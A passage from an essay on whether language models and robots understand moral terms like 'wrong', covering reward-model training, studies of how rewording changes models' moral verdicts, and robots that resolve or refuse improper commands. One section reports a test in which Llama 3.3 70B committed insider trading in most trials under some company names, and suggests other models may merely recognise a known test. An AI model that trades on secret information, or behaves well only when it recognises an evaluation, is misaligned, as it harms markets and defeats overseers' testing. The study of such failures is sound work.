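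They also find parallels in how the models work. A mechanism called attention assigns weights to how much each word matters to every other word. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", a model called BERT links "it" strongly to "that" and "pig". Brandom likewise explains "it" through its connection with earlier words, without first appealing to an actual pig. A model learns both that bachelors are unmarried and that brown cows are dangerous from how people use the words. Nothing in the text marks the first as true by meaning and the second as a matter of fact, so the model doesn't need the distinction that Quine thought nobody could draw.

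The most interesting parallel for moral language concerns norms. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually ask people to compare pairs of its answers. They train a second program to give each answer a score r, by making the following quantity small:

−ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the quantity is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for changing its earlier behaviour too much. Arai and Tsugawa compare a low score to the sanctions a community uses to enforce its norms, and they conclude that for a conversational model, correctness comes from this exchange with people.

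The comparison is apt, but the conclusion makes correctness too easy to change. Arai and Tsugawa accept that if people consistently marked a model's ethical answers down, it would probably start giving unethical ones. If the Rubenstein children did all of Rodney's ratings, Rodney would soon learn to say that reading the diary is fine, and the parents would say the children had taught the robot something false. That complaint makes sense only if the norm for "wrong" is more than the raters' preferences. Brandom insists on the same distinction between what people do and what they ought to do. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that people inside a practice can see a norm where an outside observer sees only a disposition, but this gives no way to decide which insiders to believe when the parents and the children disagree.

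They admit other difficulties too. For Brandom, the basic unit of meaning is a whole claim that someone can assert and defend. A language model works with long lists of numbers that can vary continuously, and it is unclear where in those numbers to look for a claim. Brandom also holds that only beings that reason have concepts, so his theory can't by itself show that a model has concepts.

### Association and inference

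For an inferentialist, the main question is whether a model has learned inferences or only which words tend to occur together. Lenci (2023), in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis*, distinguishes the ability to apply a word to things from the ability to relate it to other words. Someone may know that an aardvark is a nocturnal African mammal but be unable to recognise one. Lenci doesn't regard the lack of grounding as fatal, because a model can combine text with pictures. Lenci's more serious criticism is that the models of the time also lacked the ability to relate words to one another.

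Lenci asked GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, about a 60-year-old tree that was 180 cm tall last year and has since grown 20 cm. GPT-3 correctly answered that the tree is now 200 cm tall. Lenci then asked the same question about a 60-year-old friend called John, and GPT-3 gave the same answer, although people don't grow taller at that age. In another conversation, GPT-3 explained that tobacco came to Europe in 1492, then said that Cicero did not smoke and had written extensively on the dangers of tobacco. Lenci concluded that such models store a vast number of associations without organising them into theories of how trees, people or history work, and that making the models bigger would only improve the illusion.

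These were failures of inference, since GPT-3 represented the questions well enough to answer them but missed what else followed. Such failures are now in the past. Lean checked every step of the AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, so the proof can't be a string of loosely associated remarks. Models can therefore draw long chains of strict inferences, at least when a checker rejects the bad ones.

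Lenci also discusses, but only partly accepts, an older objection from Iris Berent and Gary Marcus. They argued in 2019 that people learn rules with variables, which apply to every member of a category, while neural networks extend what they have learned only to cases that resemble their training examples. A person who grasps that nobody may read another person's diary applies the rule equally to Anna's diary and to Xiomara's. Lenci replies that much of ordinary language is less regular, and that people also rely on similarity to use it. But moral rules are often meant to apply to everyone alike, so a model that handled them by resemblance would make a recognisable kind of mistake, such as applying the diary rule to Anna but not to Xiomara.

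### What a model could mean by "wrong"

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that a language model already has moral concepts before its developers teach it any values. In their theory of meaning, some experiences stand for others, as a loud noise stands for danger or a name for a person. The concept of a thing consists of everything it stands for and everything that stands for it. A child learns "fairness" by connecting it with things such as effort, reward and norms, and the way the child later uses the word very slightly changes what fairness is for everyone else.

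On this theory, fairness is a concept that belongs to a whole society and includes all the disagreements that shaped it. The closest thing to a record of those disagreements is everything people have written, and a language model is a compressed version of that. A model's words "fair" and "wrong" would therefore mean what they mean in that society, contradictions included. Pock and colleagues conclude that training a model on people's preferences removes moral systems it already contained and leaves the values of the people who trained it. They would prefer that developers write down explicit principles and have the model correct its own answers by them, since it already understands the principles.

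This resembles Pravato's view that a moral sentence expresses a cloud of propositions, one for each possible standard, and it has the same gap. Rodney needs to know which standard applies in the Rubenstein house, but Pock and colleagues say that language models fail to give one context priority over others. They consider this an advantage for understanding a society as a whole, because no single coherent mind could hold all its contradictions. It doesn't help a robot that has to give two children a straight answer. They also point out that the text models learn from is incomplete, because cultures that pass on their values by word of mouth leave little trace in it.

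"Grasping in concept" therefore covers only the connections between "wrong" and other words, which inferentialists care about most, and not the disposition to act on them that Sinclair and James Brown require. To find out whether a model has that disposition, or even applies "wrong" consistently, we have to examine its behavior.

### Whether moral verdicts survive rewording

Researchers can test a model's moral judgement without knowing the right answers by telling it the same story in different ways. If its verdict changes when nothing relevant has, at least one of the verdicts is mistaken. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this with 2,939 dilemmas from early 2025, taken from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The possible verdicts are that the narrator is at fault, the other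 person is, both are, neither is, or there is too little information.

The researchers used one model to rewrite the stories and four others to judge them: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Two people checked a hundred of the rewritten stories and agreed that every one kept the original conflict. The four judging models gave about 129,000 verdicts on the rewritten stories. The researchers also varied the instructions on a smaller sample.

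| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| nothing (the same story, three times) | 8.3% |
| a trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| a persuasive remark, such as that friends take the narrator's side | 10.8% |
| the point of view, or the forum's way of telling a story | 24.3% |
| the model must explain before it gives a verdict | 22.8% |
| the same instructions, but in a separate message from the developer | 22.5% |
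| no instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Trivial details changed the models' verdicts no more often than asking again did. Retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, though the events were the same. We can't determine the cause of these failures from the verdicts alone. A model might represent the third-person story differently, perhaps because it treats the first-person version as one side's account, or it might represent both versions in the same way but judge them differently.

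Some changes in verdict are easier to defend. In one story, a man makes tea for his girlfriend, who gets anxious from caffeine, and upsets her by asking whether she is sure she wants it. Three of the four models output the verdict that nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced the man's closing question, whether he had been wrong to ask her, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models now output the verdict that he was at fault. His actions in the story were the same, but a person might also think worse of someone who feels no doubt, so the new verdict could be a reasonable response to the added evidence.

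The effect of the instructions is harder to excuse, because whether the man was at fault can't depend on whether the model explains itself first. The last row of the table needs more caution, because without instructions the models gave advice in their own words and another model had to sort it into verdicts. When two people sorted a sample of the advice, they agreed on only 66% of it, though they agreed on 89% when they just had to say whether the narrator was to blame. The models were also more tactful, as many people would be with a friend who wanted advice, and blamed the narrator alone in 9% of cases, compared with 38% when asked for a verdict first.

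When the researchers rewrote a story, the models changed 54% of their verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 8.9% of their verdicts against the other person. Models were also more likely to change their answer to a rewritten story if their answers to the original had varied. Much of the instability therefore comes from borderline cases, where "at fault" is vague and human judges might waver too. Longer reasoning didn't help much. Four models designed to reason at length changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed, and they rechecked their reasoning most on the stories where they were least consistent.

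All the models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. The study shows what can go wrong, but current models may well fail less often.

### Changing the company's name

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tests conduct rather than opinions, using reworded versions of a published scenario in which a model can commit insider trading. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, committed insider trading in 0% of trials with some company names and in 88.7% with others. All nine kinds of rewording changed its behaviour significantly. For the larger Qwen3 235B, the rate of insider trading differed by 48.7 percentage points between the best and worst versions.

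This is the mistake Berent and Marcus would predict. The rule against insider trading contains a variable: for any company, do not trade on secret information about that company. Someone who has the rule doesn't need to hear the name. If asked, Llama would presumably answer that insider trading is wrong, so it fails either to infer from the general rule that this particular case is wrong or to act on that judgement. On James Brown's view, such conduct would count against saying that Llama believes insider trading is wrong.

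Other models did not break the rule in any version. They may have a robust objection to insider trading, or they may recognise a famous test, since the scenario had been public for some time and every version kept its basic structure. The two explanations predict different behaviour in an unfamiliar dilemma, but this test can't distinguish between them.

### When the verdict ought to change

Changing the culture tests something different from changing the wording, because the right verdict may change too, as it does for Rodney and Ralph if each follows its own household's rules. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier work in which translating a dilemma could alter a model's judgement. That change alone doesn't show whether the model adapted to the norms of people who speak the other language or had trouble with the translation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took their own dilemmas from a single forum,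 whose members have their own ideas of good behaviour.

A better test would ask a model about the same act under two different sets of household rules, then repeat this with the rules and the question reworded. The model's verdicts should depend on the rules and not on the wording. Passing would show that the model can give one context priority, which Pock and colleagues doubt, but it would not show which rules deserve to be followed.

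### A robot's question about an improper request

A robot with the right moral rules may still do moral harm by what it says. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, studied how robots respond to orders that are both improper and ambiguous. Robots at the time asked for clarification as soon as they detected ambiguity, and checked the order against their moral rules only afterwards. So a robot that would never hit anyone might respond to "punch Sean" by asking which Sean the speaker meant.

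Fifty-eight people in the United States watched a short video of a robot called Pepper in a laboratory with two computers, one of them running an experiment. They rated how permissible it would be for Pepper to knock over a computer, and how permissible Pepper would think it was. Half then watched a person ask Pepper to inspect "the computer", and the other half watched a person ask Pepper to knock it over. In both videos, Pepper asked whether the person meant the computer on the left or the one on the right. Everyone then answered the same two questions again.

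Those who had heard Pepper ask which computer to knock over now thought the robot was more willing to knock one over, and they also found doing so more permissible themselves. Their ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than the other group's, a large effect. The data on people's own views were about 310 times more probable if the two groups differed than if they did not.

Jackson and Williams point out that the robot's question may not be the cause, because the people in the second group had also heard a human ask, apparently without embarrassment, for the computer to be knocked over. That request alone might have changed their minds. A later experiment, in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), helps to settle this. Eighty people watched a video in which someone alone in an office asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version,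 Pepper asks whether to steal the green one or the red one, and in the other it says that it cannot steal either one because stealing is forbidden. The human request was the same in both, so only the robot's reply could account for a difference in people's responses.

People who had heard the question rated the theft as more permissible, and the data were 18.7 times more probable if there was a real difference than if there was none. They also thought the robot was more willing to steal, and the evidence for this was far stronger, at about 12,900 to one. They rated the robot as less intelligent too. Nobody gave ratings before watching, so the difference in permissibility may have arisen because the refusal strengthened people's objection to stealing, not because the question weakened it. The two experiments make a good case that a robot's reply affects people's norms, but they measured only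 what people said immediately afterwards, not what anyone did.

The robot failed to infer what its own question implied. It understood the order and would have correctly refused once it knew which box the person meant. But in conversation, we assume that people ask only for information they need. The robot would have refused whatever the colour of the box, so by asking about the colour it suggested that it might agree. DCEC has a rule for what listeners conclude when someone tells them something, but the rule doesn't cover questions.

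### Checking the readings first

Jackson and Williams corrected this by changing the order of the steps. Their program lists every possible reading of an ambiguous command and tries out each one in a separate copy of the robot's model of the world. It counts a reading as acceptable if it finds a way to obey that the robot can carry out and that involves no forbidden act or state. The robot's reply depends on how many readings are acceptable. In their demonstration, the robot is forbidden to destroy things or to fetch a fragile vase.

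| Command | Acceptable readings | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Get the notebook. | two, the red one and the green one | asks which one |
| Get the vase. | one, the plastic vase | says that it assumes this one, and fetches it |
| Destroy the notebook. | none | explains why it can destroy neither |

In the second row, the robot goes beyond politeness and uses its own rules to decide what the speaker meant, because "the vase" could mean either vase. This works as long as people usually want what is permitted. If the speaker wanted the fragile vase, the robot has misrepresented the request, though it has done nothing forbidden. Jackson and Williams accept this risk because asking every time would burden people who mean well, but they suggest that a robot should ask when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

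### Norms that settle what a sentence is about

People use norms this way all the time. In *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution*, Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz showed 54 people pictures of two or more mugs and asked which mug a character would pick up. The words in each scene didn't determine the answer.

| Scene | Most people's choice | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob reaches for a mug in a café | his own | 98.1% |
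| a waiter comes to the table | the empty one | 96.2% |
| Adam is about to knock his coffee off the table | Adam's, although Bob is the one reaching | 88.8% |
| Adam is cleaning up | a dirty one | 81.4% |
| Adam is cooking | a clean one | 88.8% |

The last two scenes used the same picture and differed only in purpose. In the third scene, people set aside the norm against touching someone else's mug because preventing an accident mattered more.

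This complicates the distinction between representing a sentence and drawing inferences from it. A robot can't represent what "bring the mug" means until it knows which mug, and working that out may require reasoning about what people ought to do with mugs. Putnam similarly claimed that interpreting people in general involves asking what it would be reasonable for them to think. Mugs are an easy case, but they suggest that interpreting moral language and reasoning about it can't always be split between two programs.

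Abrams and colleagues built the reasoning into a robot by writing rules for 20 combinations of action, object, setting and purpose. When someone says "grab the mug", the robot lists the mugs it can see and rules out any it could not grab without violating a norm. It picked the dirty mug when it was cleaning up and the clean one when it was cooking. But the researchers told it which task it was doing, so the demonstration left out the hardest part of the grounding.

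The rules also show how hard it is to write norms down. The rule against touching another person's things contains an exception for danger. A fuller version would need more exceptions, such as for permission, lost property, or a mug blocking the sink, just as the rule that a cat has four legs needs an exception for cats that something has happened to. Abrams and colleagues can add such exceptions easily, but only after someone has thought of them.

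Abrams and colleagues also tried the mug examples on GPT-3. When the context was serving dinner, it selected the clean mug and produced the norm when asked. When they changed the context to cleaning, it still selected the clean mug and produced the same norm. It represented the request wrongly because it hadn't inferred what the new purpose implied. GPT-3 is an old model, and they expected that better ones might overcome this weakness.

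### From a spoken command to a formula

Jackson, Li and colleagues, in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, describe a system that lets a robot interpret a spoken request and refuse it. The system converts speech to text, then uses a grammar to translate the text into a logical formula. Other programs determine whether "Can you get the ball?" is a question or a request, and which ball the speaker means. A planner then searches for a series of actions that would achieve the goal.

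Each norm has a context C and something x that it forbids or requires in that context. The planner turns norms into conditions on every step k of a plan:

- **x is forbidden in C:** never C and x together at step k, or ¬(Cₖ ∧ xₖ).
- **x is obligatory in C:** never C without x at step k, or ¬(Cₖ ∧ ¬xₖ).

In the test, a person tells the robot to report who is in the room. The robot must first make a noise to get people's attention and then take a picture. It also has a rule against taking pictures in a washroom. In the corridor, the laboratory and the study room, the planner returned the three actions in order. In the washroom, it found no plan and reported that taking a picture was incompatible with being there. The robot had to infer this conflict, because the command itself contains nothing improper. An earlier version of the system checked only whether the next action was forbidden, and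 would have missed a problem two steps ahead.

The robot recognises the room by laser scanning, which grounds the word "washroom" in the building. But the researchers played back recorded scans, had the robot plan without acting, and entered the norm by hand. Their formula requires that, at every moment, the robot either has not taken a picture or is not in the washroom. If "has taken a picture" stays true once it becomes true, the formula also bans a robot that took a picture in the corridor from entering a washroom afterwards. This doesn't affect the test, where each plan stays in one room, but in a longer plan the planner would enforce the mistaken rule.

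That is a person's failure of representation. If a language model did the translation instead, the model would be the one making such mistakes. Abrams and colleagues suggest letting a language model propose the first interpretation of a command and checking it against explicit rules, or having the model draft large numbers of norms for people to approve. Either plan could spare the Rubensteins from learning logic. But the rules can catch only formulas that break them. If the model translated "Don't read private papers aloud" as a ban on reading private papers silently, the logic would contain no error, and Rodney could read the diary aloud with a valid proof that it was allowed to.

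### Looking for uncomputability in the failures

If a better program on the same kind of hardware can avoid a mistake, uncomputability didn't cause it. By this standard, uncomputability caused none of the failures above. Jackson and Williams got rid of the misleading question by checking the rules earlier. A program could make a model's trading independent of a company's name by replacing every name with "Company A" before the model sees it. The washroom rule needs only a formula about taking a picture instead of having taken one.

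Undecidability would also look different, because it makes a program search forever or run out of time. The models in the rewording tests answered promptly, then gave a different answer when the same question was reworded. Their verdicts were least stable where the question of who was "at fault" has no clear answer, which is a sign of vagueness. The washroom planner avoids undecidability because it handles a fixed list of rooms, objects and actions and turns the problem into propositional logic.

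In a cluttered house, "Take the thing to the place" might have thousands of readings, and Jackson and Williams say that trying them all could be too much work for a robot. A person would ask what the speaker meant, and a robot could do the same, as long as none of the likely readings is improper.

None of this refutes Bringsjord and colleagues, because their claim covers an unlimited range of sentences and every test is finite. A model could score perfectly on all 2,939 dilemmas, in every wording, and they could still say it doesn't understand the word "wrong". By the same reasoning, they can't cite a model's failure on such a test as evidence for their view. The engineers who have to make Rodney safe around a guest's diary can learn more from the failures, since each failure shows them something they can repair.
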